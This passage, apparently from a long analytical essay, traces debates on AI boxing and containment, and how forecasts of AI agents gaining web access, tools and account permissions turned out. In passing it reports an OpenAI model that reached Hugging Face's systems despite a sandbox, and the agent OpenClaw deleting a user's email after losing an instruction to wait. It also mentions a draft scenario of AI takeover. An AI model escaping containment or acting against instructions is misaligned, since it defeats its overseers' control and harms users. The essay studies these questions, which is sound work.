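Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, put the prediction into an academic journal. They thought boxes and oracles would be of limited value because owners would have many reasons to release what was inside. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, then explicitly separated an AI that escapes from one that people release, and gave four reasons for releasing it:

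- *Profit or competition.* A company that let AI run its business could outcompete one that didn't.
- *Moral or personal feeling.* A designer might come to see the AI as something like a child with a right to act freely.
- *Confidence.* The builders might think the AI too weak to be dangerous, or believe, rightly or wrongly, that it shared human values.
- *Desperation.* A dying person, or the losing side in a war, might take a risk that nobody else would.

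Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, added criminal and terrorist motives for releasing an AI. An AI could also gain control without anyone releasing it, if people got used to following its recommendations.

Profit and confidence explain most of what has happened since. OpenAI connected WebGPT to the web partly because it judged the model too weak to do much harm. Sotala also expected the danger of a malfunction to hold back large, established companies and to tempt startups to go further. AI models gained standing access to people's accounts in roughly that order, with startups before large companies, except that individual programmers went first, with Auto-GPT and OpenClaw coming before Muse and dots.

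Sotala later complained on LessWrong that the published debate had neglected this point. The papers by Chalmers and by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed only whether containment was feasible, as if successful containment would be enough. Another commenter replied that everyone doing useful work on oracles already knew it wasn't. According to this commenter, these people hoped that one careful project would have the only oracle for perhaps six months and use that time to make the world safe, but they avoided saying so in public because it would sound like a request to let them run the universe.

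### The unnamed skeptics

As Yudkowsky and Soares remember the debate of about 2010, skeptics thought that boxing was inevitable and that no builder would be "dumb enough" to let an AI act freely. Yudkowsky and Soares don't name or quote any of these skeptics.

Some people probably did argue that a careful builder would keep AI in a box. In 2016 Sotala called it a "somewhat common argument" that AI posed no threat because people would keep it contained. In 2012 a commenter on Karnofsky's post said that most ordinary people suggest keeping the AI in a box when they hear about the problem. But neither writer named anyone who held this view, and both disagreed with it, so they may have made it sound cruder than it was.

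Karnofsky comes closest to being a named example of the skeptics' view. He thought it imprudent to let an unproven AI act, writing that this would go against conventional wisdom, but he also discussed what to do about programmers who did it anyway. Chalmers was further from the skeptics' view. He wrote that many of the benefits of advanced AI might lie in giving it access to the internet and to physical machines.

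By their own account, Yudkowsky and Soares answered the skeptics by arguing that a box could be safe or useful but not both, rather than by predicting that laboratories would skip the box. An AI whose computers were buried under a dozen metres of concrete would harm nobody, but it would also cure no diseases. If it could talk to just one person, whom they call Alice, and she built the inventions it described without fully understanding them, the AI could act on the world through her. This is a version of the prediction that boxing would fail. Sotala recalled that Yudkowsky had also briefly mentioned the prediction that laboratories would skip the box, but had mostly argued that nobody can contain a superintelligence.

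Yudkowsky and Soares now call the question "rather quaint", since laboratories routinely connect their models to the internet and let them run code. In a companion page, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, they say laboratories do this for business reasons, because users want agents. This is also Gwern's first premise, and it does not rely on the AI-box games.

### Reactions to WebGPT and Bing Chat

In December 2021 a LessWrong user asked whether OpenAI had let GPT-3 out of the box by building WebGPT, and what people should learn from it. Someone replied that the only reason OpenAI had not let out an artificial general intelligence (an AI with the full range of human abilities) was that it didn't have one yet.

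WebGPT could only follow links. Following a link sends a GET request, which by convention changes nothing on the site that receives it, but another commenter pointed out that many websites ignore this convention. Browsers used to fetch links in advance to save time, and this sometimes logged users out, deleted files or banned people without a click, which is partly why browsers became less aggressive about it. OpenAI relied on the same convention for ChatGPT's first browser.

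A third commenter concluded that anyone who talks about boxing should admit that the organisations likely to build advanced AI don't do it. Someone joked in reply that true AI boxing had never been tried, a play on the same claim about communism.

The longest dispute took place in 2022, under a post about OpenAI by Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT. Hilton had argued elsewhere that more capable models need less access to the outside world to do harm, so restrictions would have to be very strict to make much difference. He argued that such strict restrictions would hinder research, and that it was better to find problems while the stakes were low.

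Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if even slight access could let a capable model do great harm, laboratories should restrict access tightly, and that Hilton seemed to be rejecting this because it was inconvenient. Habryka did not think connecting GPT-3 to the web was dangerous. He worried that other developers would follow, and that training a model to act online would reward it for becoming more strategic in a setting where people could hardly supervise it. He thought OpenAI's job was to lead by doing the obvious safe things, which would "hopefully include boxing".

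Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, defended WebGPT. He would rather have weaker models with more access than stronger models with less, because he thought most of the danger came from making models smarter. He argued that keeping a smart and hostile AI off the internet would be unstable, because a single leak could be catastrophic, and that developers should instead build an AI that would not attack them if it had the chance. Christiano put WebGPT's share of the risk from OpenAI's work at under 0.1%, while Habryka thought 1% was a more reasonable starting point. Christiano thought the best argument against the project was that such an impressive demonstration might speed up the whole field.

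Much of this disagreement is about how much more capable a model would have to be to cause a catastrophe without web access than with it. Cutting off the web helps only while a model's capability is between those two levels. Christiano thought the gap was small, and Hilton did not find it a persuasive reason for caution. Habryka pointed out that many plans for making AI safe depended on the gap, because they involved getting useful work out of models that people didn't fully trust.

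Ordinary harms are little evidence of how large that gap is, but they show that access can matter long before a model is brilliant, as it did when OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email. There is also some newer evidence that boxing can fail, since the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had been in a sandbox.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, gave up on boxing in February 2023 because powerful models were already being connected to the internet, not because of doubts about whether it worked. Millidge had been more optimistic about boxing than most people on LessWrong. Millidge thought builders could add many independent layers of security, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat defences it knew nothing about. "However, clearly that ship has sailed," Millidge wrote. Microsoft had just put a powerful OpenAI model online in Bing, and a free programming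 library called Langchain let anyone with an open model and a few graphics chips do something similar.

A month before OpenAI announced plugins, Millidge correctly predicted that connecting models to the internet immediately would become the default. Millidge also thought developers would probably connect future models during training, which has been less consistently true. Anthropic, for example, kept Claude off the internet while training it to use a computer.

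### Did safety researchers ever ask for boxing?

Some LessWrong users thought safety researchers were partly to blame for developers not boxing AI. One of them, writing after the plugin launch, told the history as a short comedy. In it, Yudkowsky says AI will kill everyone, the optimists propose a box, and he convinces them that a box won't work. Twenty years later the optimists don't bother with one, and the safety researchers are shocked. The writer wondered whether a strong campaign for boxing would have delayed Bing Chat and plugins by a year or two, and found it strange to complain when "no one ever said" that laboratories needed to box their AI.

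Another user had made the same charge after WebGPT, arguing that if safety researchers had supported boxing, they could have pressed laboratories to stop connecting models to the web and to command lines, or at least to publish their precautions. A third recalled proposing to train an AI on data that left out people and computers and study it in a sandbox. Safety researchers had replied that this would gain only a little time, but some came to support the idea a few months later, after seeing what companies were doing.

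These critics wanted researchers to value partial solutions. One expected to lose a hundred games in a row to the chess program Stockfish if it played without its queen, but to win most games if it also played without its rooks. By the same logic, a box that could not hold a superintelligence forever might still hold a somewhat weaker AI, or give people some warning.

The charge overstates the history. Chalmers wrote that people should "certainly" design AI in virtual worlds, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted physical barriers in all cases. In the discussion of the AI-box games, one participant reported that almost everyone they had asked at the Singularity Institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supported some form of boxing. Another user replied to the critics that researchers agreed a box could not hold an improving AI for long, but had never agreed to rule out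 using one to gain a few months or years.

The critics have a stronger case about what researchers asked companies to do. The early proposals were about future superhuman machines and gave laboratories no rule for handling a model like GPT-3. By 2022, someone who knew people at the leading laboratories had trouble naming anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing, and could think of only a small minority at DeepMind. Habryka did find a milder form of the idea in a plan to have language models help with safety research, where OpenAI noted that the models would not need unrestricted internet access for that work.

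It is hard to say what a campaign would have achieved. Christiano thought OpenAI probably would not have gone ahead with WebGPT if anyone had made a convincing case that it was harmful, which suggests that argument could have influenced at least one project. But even one of the critics thought OpenAI and its competitors would probably have resisted boxing, because they wanted the most capable products possible. OpenAI chose to restrict ChatGPT's first browser and code sandbox, so outside pressure might have made such limits last longer, though it could not have forced Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote Auto-GPT, to adopt them.

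## Dated predictions by individuals, from 2021 to 2025

Most people who argued about AI boxing gave no dates. Gwern, for instance, expected agent AIs to beat tool AIs but did not say when. From 2021, several people published predictions about agents and assistants for specific years, most of which have now passed.

### "What 2026 looks like"

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is the oldest and most detailed of these predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. He described 2022 as realistically as he could, then described 2023 as if that account had come true, and continued year by year to 2026. He expected real events to diverge from his story quickly.

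Much of the story is about propaganda, computer chips and what chatbots would say about their feelings. The table picks out the parts about tools, agents and assistants:

| Year | Kokotajlo's story | What happened |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 2022 | People dream of an assistant that can go online and buy them a USB stick, or build a website from their files. The first apps aren't very useful. | Adept demonstrates ACT-1. ChatGPT launches without tools. |
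| 2023 | Assistants seem to be just around the corner. Startups raise a lot of money, but most of their apps don't work. | ChatGPT gets browsing, plugins and a code interpreter. Auto-GPT becomes famous but seldom finishes a task. |
| 2024 | Some of the apps start to work. Models that write notes to themselves get distracted, and for most tasks they aren't reliable. | ChatGPT gets memory. Developers get computer use, which fails most tasks in the standard test. |
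| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts. Developers let models run for longer before they answer. | Coding agents spread. ChatGPT agent can shop online but asks before it buys. |
| 2026 | Assistants finally work. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, which can also order their toothpaste. | OpenClaw, Muse and dots act through people's own accounts. |

Kokotajlo used the word "bureaucracy" for the software that would turn a model into an assistant. One part would receive the command and pass it to another, such as a "smart buyer", which would search for products, compare prices and reviews, and make the purchase. Developers now call similar software a scaffold.

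Kokotajlo's story fits 2023 especially well. Auto-GPT had most of the affordances of the assistants he imagined, and it failed much as he described, by losing track of what it had already done. He also correctly predicted that people would be excited about assistants years before they worked.

He was less accurate about how people would use agents. Most of his examples are shopping errands, whereas Stein's figures suggest that people use agents mainly for software development. The website builder, which he mentioned only briefly, was closer to that use. His assistant buys the USB stick without stopping for approval, which OpenAI's agents still can't do. The story doesn't explicitly mention a chatbot remembering a user between conversations, although ChatGPT could do this by 2024.

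### Kokotajlo's own account, and an outside one

In an interview with the magazine editor Clara Collier, Kokotajlo recalled predicting that good agents would arrive in 2025, with computer use, web browsing and the ability to run for long periods (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). The 2025 entry in his original text covers Diplomacy and longer-running models, but an assistant that can use the internet reliably doesn't appear until 2026. ChatGPT agent went on sale in July 2025, so the date he remembered was right for general availability, while the date he wrote was a year late. The written date was more accurate for when assistants worked well.

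Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been "totally wrong" about how models would be trained. In the story, developers train language models on games such as Diplomacy, which involves negotiation and betrayal, and the skills carry over to ordinary tasks. In reality, developers trained agents on mathematics, programming and web research. Video games were a poor commercial choice because processing so many images is expensive and few customers would pay much more for a chatbot that plays Minecraft.

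In Kokotajlo's story, assistants arrive in 2026, a year after AI masters Diplomacy. An AI called Cicero played the game well by late 2022, three years ahead of his schedule, but working assistants did not follow in 2023. This weakens the case that he understood why assistants would arrive in 2026. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had reasoned about the obvious next step for the technology at each stage, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

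In February 2025 an outside reader extracted 35 predictions from the entries for 2022 to 2024 and graded them:

| Year | Predictions graded | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The last row adds up the yearly figures. The grader's own total row has 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, which leaves two predictions out.

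More than half of the predictions were correct, though the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader spent only about an hour grading and relied mostly on intuition. Some predictions were very loose, such as the claim that hype was building in 2022, and only a few concerned agents. The grader thought Kokotajlo had predicted technology better than its effects on society, and had somewhat underestimated what AI would be able to do. Scott Alexander, a writer who later worked with Kokotajlo, listed similar failures in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, including a predicted wave of AI propaganda that never came.

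The story stops at 2026 because Kokotajlo found the next chapter too hard to write. He later said that in his unfinished draft, AI takes over the world in 2027. When Collier asked how much his record so far should raise her confidence in his later forecasts, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo later founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. On 3 April 2025, he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, another chronological story, which leads to superhuman AI within a few years. In its first chapter, set in mid-2025, companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito through the delivery service DoorDash or add up a month's spending in a spreadsheet. These agents ask users to confirm purchases and "struggle to get widespread usage". Meanwhile, coding and research agents begin to transform their professions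 with less public attention.

In early 2026 the group reviewed its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, changes the story places a year after publication would take about a year and a half. The group got this figure by comparing actual progress with predicted progress on each measure. For example, it had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

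The result depends on the averaging method. The group averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a higher figure, 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. None of these figures measures how quickly companies gave models tools, memory and execution rights.

The AI Futures Project judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, including the one about personal assistants. As evidence, it cited an animation in OpenAI's launch post in which ChatGPT agent books a trip. It also noted that such agents had not caught on, which agrees with The Information's report that ChatGPT agent lost most of its weekly users within months. For coding agents, it pointed out that Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $500 million by September 2025. The story had also suggested that people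 would use agents especially heavily through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams, and the group conceded that they had not.

These predictions were fairly easy. When *AI 2027* came out, Operator had been on sale for ten weeks and already offered both shopping and approval steps, so Kokotajlo and his colleagues were predicting a better version of an existing product. The prediction that people would not take to it was riskier, since OpenAI was promoting such agents heavily.

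*Checking in on AI-2027* (October 2025), an outside review, judged the numerical forecasts more favorably. *AI 2027* had predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, by mid-2025, which the reviewer took to mean August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell about three points short at the end of September, and an agent from Simular reached about 70% a few days later. The reviewer concluded that the scenario was running weeks rather than months late.

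Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* disagreed. One calculated that a forecast made only four months ahead was off by at least 20% to 25% if it came true a month or two late. This reader argued that even a committed sceptic would hardly have missed by more, because few people had found the predictions for 2025 radical at the time. Another objected that the forecast was about the original OSWorld, not the corrected version.

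The first of these objections is strong. The median forecast in a survey reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* put the best OSWorld score at 60% at the end of 2025, and the forecast in *AI 2027* was only slightly bolder and closer to the truth. Self-grading is a smaller problem, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their calculations and reported that their predictions had been too fast. They also acted on the results. During 2025 they pushed back their expected dates for automated programming, then moved them earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026).

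### Richard Ngo's list for the end of 2025

In spring 2023, around the time of the plugin launch, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a set of predictions in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023). He proposed measuring AI by the time a human expert would need for a task. A "1-minute AGI" beats most experts on most intellectual tasks when the experts have one minute for each. Ngo thought the models of 2023 had passed the one-second level and were close to one minute. He expected systems to reach the one-hour level in another couple of years, when they could do tasks such as running errands online.

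Ngo gave each item on the list a probability of more than 50%. In the three items about agents, Ngo predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would design, code and distribute all but the most complex apps without help. It would also beat any human at any computer task that an office worker can do in ten minutes. But the best humans would still be better at sticking to a plan over several days.

The item about apps came roughly true. By mid-2025 a user could give Claude Code a vague description and have a working application in ten minutes. To distribute the app, the agent also needed access to a hosting service or an app store, which users could provide. On the prediction market Manifold, traders in *Neural Nets will be able to design, code and distribute whole apps* put the chance at only 29% at one point before the deadline. One trader had called the idea impossible, arguing that AI couldn't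 read a sentence, let alone technical documentation. But the market's criteria were much stricter. An app would have counted only if it attracted, for example, 100,000 users, which depends on whether people want the app as well as whether AI can make it.

Ngo was too early in predicting that AI would beat any human at any ten-minute office task. At the end of 2025, the best agent had only just met a far lower standard by passing the students' average on OSWorld's much shorter tasks.

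The limit on longer plans held until the deadline but may not last long after it. In the comments under *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Kokotajlo predicted that AI would overcome the remaining limits by the end of 2027, apart perhaps from manual labour. Ngo expected AI to take six or seven years to manage several-day plans. Ngo reasoned that a day's work is about 10,000 seconds, so going from one second to a day takes four tenfold increases, or six years at a year and a half each. Ngo called this rate a rough guess and said a careful study might find it to be twice or half as fast. Kokotajlo replied that the increases would come faster and faster, partly because AI would speed up AI research.

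Cursor's week-long browser project came only weeks after Ngo's deadline and counts somewhat in Kokotajlo's favour. But the result was buggy and fell short of the robust planning Ngo had in mind.

### Agents "join the workforce"

In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. A year later, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) treated this as a failed prediction and resolved to stop reacting to forecasts and look at the effects of existing technology. According to a summary by hapticpaper (2026), *Why didn't AI join the workforce in 2025*, Newport had reported on an agent that spent a long time failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

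Whether 2025 was the year of agents depends on what counts as an agent. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy compared an agent to an employee or intern someone might hire, and said that by this standard agents "just don't work". The day before, Willison (2025), who prefers a different definition, had accepted that 2025 was the year of agents.

It also depends on the kind of company. Programmers adopted agents quickly, as Claude Code's revenue shows, but evidence that they produced more was mixed. The AI Futures Project contrasts a randomised trial by the research group METR, in which early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers, with a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI had doubled their coding speed. Outside software, there was much less evidence of agents doing an employee's work. Altman had written only that this "may" happen, a prediction so vague and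 hedged that it could hardly have failed outright.

The investment firm Radical Ventures predicted that web agents would go mainstream in 2025 and become the next major consumer use of AI. At the end of the year, it listed several new web agents but still marked the prediction wrong (Radical Ventures, 2025). Muse was the first agent to come close to fulfilling the prediction, reaching the top of Apple's App Store in September 2026, about nine months after the deadline.

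### Dwarkesh Patel's doubts about computer use

Some forecasters expected slower progress. In June 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel disagreed with two guests from Anthropic, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who expected reliable computer use by the end of 2026. Patel (2025) wrote in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that, under their forecast, a user could tell an agent "Go do my taxes" and it would search the user's email, Slack messages and Amazon orders, write to people for missing invoices, decide which purchases were business expenses, ask about the doubtful cases, and submit the form.

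Patel gave three reasons for doubt:

- *Slow feedback.* Training by trial and error needs a result to learn from. If a task takes two hours, the agent has to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and processing screenshots adds to the cost.
- *Little data.* Language models learned from an enormous amount of text on the internet. No similar collection exists of people operating computers.
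- *Slow engineering.* Training models to reason by having them solve mathematics and coding problems seems a simple idea, yet it took OpenAI well over a year after GPT-4 to release a model trained that way. Computer use looked harder.

Patel thought computer use was in its "GPT 2 era", a reference to a 2019 model that could write passable text but was not much use. GPT-4 came four years after GPT-2. By analogy, Patel estimated a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week. Patel expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, but not an agent that could handle such a project alone.

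Progress on short tasks was faster than this suggests. Claude models' scores on OSWorld roughly doubled in just over a year. In March, Kirgis (2026) wrote in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* that agents could now more or less use a computer, but so slowly that people would still want to do the tasks themselves. By September, Furze (2026) had tried Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and wrote in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that computer use was mostly solved.

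Patel was betting on long, untidy projects, where agents have done less well. Fable 5.1 still failed most of the tasks in the harder OSWorld test. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a forecasting blog, reported in August that nobody had clearly shown an agent organising a birthday party for about 20 children without help. Its author had given this an 80% chance of being possible by the end of the year. Organising a wedding with 100 guests was still far beyond what agents could do.

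Taxes themselves fall somewhere in between. During the 2026 tax season, Claude could connect to TurboTax and prepare a simple return, according to *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, whose author still chose to wait because some documents were missing. In June, Magnetic launched an agent that was supposed to handle nearly all the preparation of a personal return, as Gaetano (2026) reported in *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee*. Both rely on direct connections or specialised software as well as the model, which gets around Patel's argument about the shortage of data on clicking and scrolling. But neither seems to chase suppliers for a week's worth of missing invoices.

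With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas and Bricken look nearly right about short tasks and too optimistic about the whole job. Agents already have most of the tools and permissions the job requires. An agent can read someone's email, write to suppliers and fill in forms on a website where that person is signed in, but it is not reliable enough to do all of this for a week without a serious mistake.

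Patel also complained that a model could pick up a user's preferences within a session but lost them at the end, and that a written summary was a poor replacement. Claude Code would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. Eight months later, OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email after a summary left out the instruction to wait. Patel didn't foresee that incident, but he had already identified the weakness behind it. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

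### Gary Marcus and the sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, described the agents of 2025 as "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools", a remark hapticpaper takes from Newport. He also made checkable predictions, including one about a list of hard tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had drawn up for a bet about 2027. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025, and perhaps none reliably.

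jessicata, a LessWrong user who grades AI predictions every year, marked this correct and thought that AI could pass one task at most, on reading comprehension. A reader replied that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably manage another, which was to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description. Marcus would still have been right with both.

Marcus also predicted that agents would not greatly speed up AI research by the end of 2025. AGI Friday's *Claude Cooks* judged this correct too. Its author was not a neutral judge, having made the same prediction, but the AI Futures Project also found that AI was speeding up research less than *AI 2027* had forecast.

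Both predictions concern what agents would achieve. They would have come true whether or not companies let agents read email or run commands, so they don't show whether Marcus expected companies to allow this. A sceptic could be right about how badly agents worked in 2025 without foreseeing how many accounts people would let them use.

### The forecasts compared

The table applies the three tests of a forecast to each of these predictions:

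| Forecast | Named the affordance? | Right about the date? | Right about use? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | Yes: browsing, buying and using a person's files | Within about a year | Partly: too much shopping, too little software |
| Ngo, spring 2023 | Only in part: distributing apps | Yes for apps, too early for office tasks | Yes for software |
| Altman, January 2025 | No | Arguably for programming, too early elsewhere | Partly: mostly programmers |
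| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Yes: ordering, spreadsheets and purchase approval | Yes, or slightly early | Yes, including weak demand from consumers |
| Patel, June 2025 | Yes: email, messages, purchase records and tax filing | Too slow on short tasks; the tax bet runs to 2028 | Too early to judge |
| Marcus, 2025 | No | Yes | Not applicable |

When these forecasters got dates wrong, the cause was usually how well the models worked, and never a company's refusal to grant an affordance the forecaster had expected. In all their examples, a person asks the assistant for the burrito, the toothpaste or the tax return. None describes an agent like a dot, which looks for work when nobody has given it any.

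This is a small and unrepresentative group. jessicata found that most of the predictions about 2025 in a larger collection had expected too much, and suggested that one reason is that people who make striking predictions about the next year or two tend to expect AI to be impressive. One such person had written that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

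Successful forecasts are also easier to remember. Kokotajlo's story is famous partly because so much of it came true, while few people have heard of *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), which gives an F to its author's prediction that by the end of 2023 an AI would be able to pick up a random video game and usually earn at least one achievement in it. Hardly anyone else wrote a history as detailed as Kokotajlo's in 2021. If hundreds of people had, luck alone might have made one of them look prophetic. In his original post, Kokotajlo challenged future critics to produce a story of their own from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

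## What surveys and forecasting tournaments asked and predicted

Unlike Kokotajlo's story or Ngo's list, a survey puts the same questions to hundreds or thousands of people before anyone knows the answers. But the big surveys of AI progress barely covered affordances, so they provide little evidence of whether respondents foresaw how fast models would gain them.

### What the questions covered

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023, seven months after OpenAI announced plugins. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, had run earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022.

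Respondents estimated when 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, would become "feasible" for AI. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could have AI doing it within a year if it chose to. The instructions added, "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." This wording deliberately excludes decisions about what a model may access. If a laboratory has a model that could run a bank's telephone service but refuses to connect it to customers' accounts, the task still counts as feasible. None of the 39 tasks is about when anyone would give a model tools, memory or execution rights.

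At least eight of them take one for granted, though. Two are about answering easily searchable questions better than an expert, with internet access. One is telephone banking, including jobs such as ordering a replacement card. The other five were new in 2023 and read like work for an agent:

- Download an open-source language model and train it further
- Find and fix a security flaw in widely used software
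- Repeat a published machine learning study
- Carry out a new study and write the paper
- Build a website that can take payments

The AI has to do each of these tasks without further human input, and a model that can only return text could do none of them. Respondents had to assume that somebody would let AI go online and run code, so they were estimating only how soon it would do the tasks well enough.

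AI Digest, a website that explains AI to general readers, ran a smaller survey about 2025 alone, gathering predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) lists eight questions, or eleven if the four parts of one are counted separately. Five are about test scores, four about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models, one about company revenue and one about public concern. None is about models gaining tools, memory or execution rights. According to Epoch AI, about half of the survey dealt with tests related to research because it was meant to track a view of the future like that of *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research.

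AI Digest's survey came closest to covering deployment with a question about the best score on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, but that score measures capability. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could order groceries, three days after the survey closed, so a question about when the company would sell such an agent would have had an answer that week.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly put new questions to experts since June 2025. The questions the institute highlighted from the first three rounds covered mathematics, drug discovery, electricity, self-driving taxis, AI companions and the use of AI at work. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round on artificial general intelligence and how long a task AI can complete. All these questions concern what AI will achieve and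 how much people will use it. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round in May and June 2026 that included a question about permission, in which panelists estimated the probability that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. That question concerned a government's decision about a whole model rather than a company's decision about what its model may do.

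Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the prediction market Manifold have far more questions, many of them written by users. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, last updated in June 2026, collects 123 predictions from the two sites. Judging by their short titles, none is about when a company will let AI browse the web, use a person's accounts or spend money. The closest are about an AI smartphone going on sale and AI editing Wikipedia unassisted. Another gives a 76% chance that AI will match an average accountant at preparing taxes by about the start of 2028, but it doesn't cover whether anyone will let AI file the return.

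These 123 questions are a selection, and all concern the future, so the list omits any that had already been settled. Someone may well have asked about browsing or purchases in 2022. The Manifold market on whether AI could build and distribute whole apps was fairly close to such a question.

The AI Impacts and AI Digest surveys show how well respondents judged capability, but they can't show that respondents misjudged when companies would let models browse or run code, because nobody asked them about that.

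### What AI researchers expected

Each researcher in the 2023 survey estimated dates for four tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Half of the researchers named the years by which they thought a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues turned these answers into a single date in three steps:

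1. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gave a probability for every year.
2. They averaged everybody's curves.
3. They read off the year in which the average reached 50%.

The result is the middle of a very wide range of opinions. By this measure, 33 of the 39 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

The researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to build the payment website by 2028. It is hard to say exactly when AI reached this milestone, because the question set no standard for the site, such as how secure it had to be. By mid-2025, coding agents were building working applications from short descriptions, and connecting an application to an existing payment service is routine programming. A reasonable estimate is therefore 2025, or even 2024, since a task counted as feasible up to a year before a laboratory had AI doing it.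 On that estimate, the researchers' date was about three years too late, even though they were forecasting only about five years ahead. A later date might be reasonable if the site had to be safe enough for strangers to trust with their card details. To take real money, the site would also need an account with a payment company, which a person would normally have to open.

The researchers' forecast for mathematics was much further off. They expected AI to need 27 years, until about 2050, to have an even chance of solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The survey's wording rules out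 human help along the way, so under a strict reading this solution might not count, but 2050 now looks far too late.

Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2061. The date was almost unchanged in 2022, at 2060, but by October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had moved to 2047. Dates for individual tasks moved much less, by an average of one year between 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who published a revised version of their paper in 2025, also compared the task forecasts with those from 2016 and found that 15 of 18 had moved later.

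Small changes in the wording of the question changed the forecasts a lot. Researchers asked to name years put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away. Given that gap, a three-year error in the forecast for the payment website is not strong evidence of poor forecasting.

An even larger gap separated tasks from jobs. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. This is odd, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but in the 2024 version they suggested that some respondents might have answered the question about jobs as if it required adoption. If so, those respondents expected society to withhold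 work from machines for decades after machines could do it, and their answers would be the closest the survey came to a forecast about permission. But the question about jobs also followed several about particular occupations, and thinking about surgeons and truck drivers may have been enough to make respondents more cautious.

Only 15% of the researchers who received the survey answered it. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and didn't respond, and found no sign of a strong bias. But people working in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as researchers in general, and they were the most likely to know what companies planned to let their models do.

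### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

Epoch AI compared the AI Digest forecasts with the results. The last column below shows the gain the median forecaster expected as a percentage of the actual gain, so a figure under 100% means progress was faster than expected.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Expected share of the gain |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
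| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
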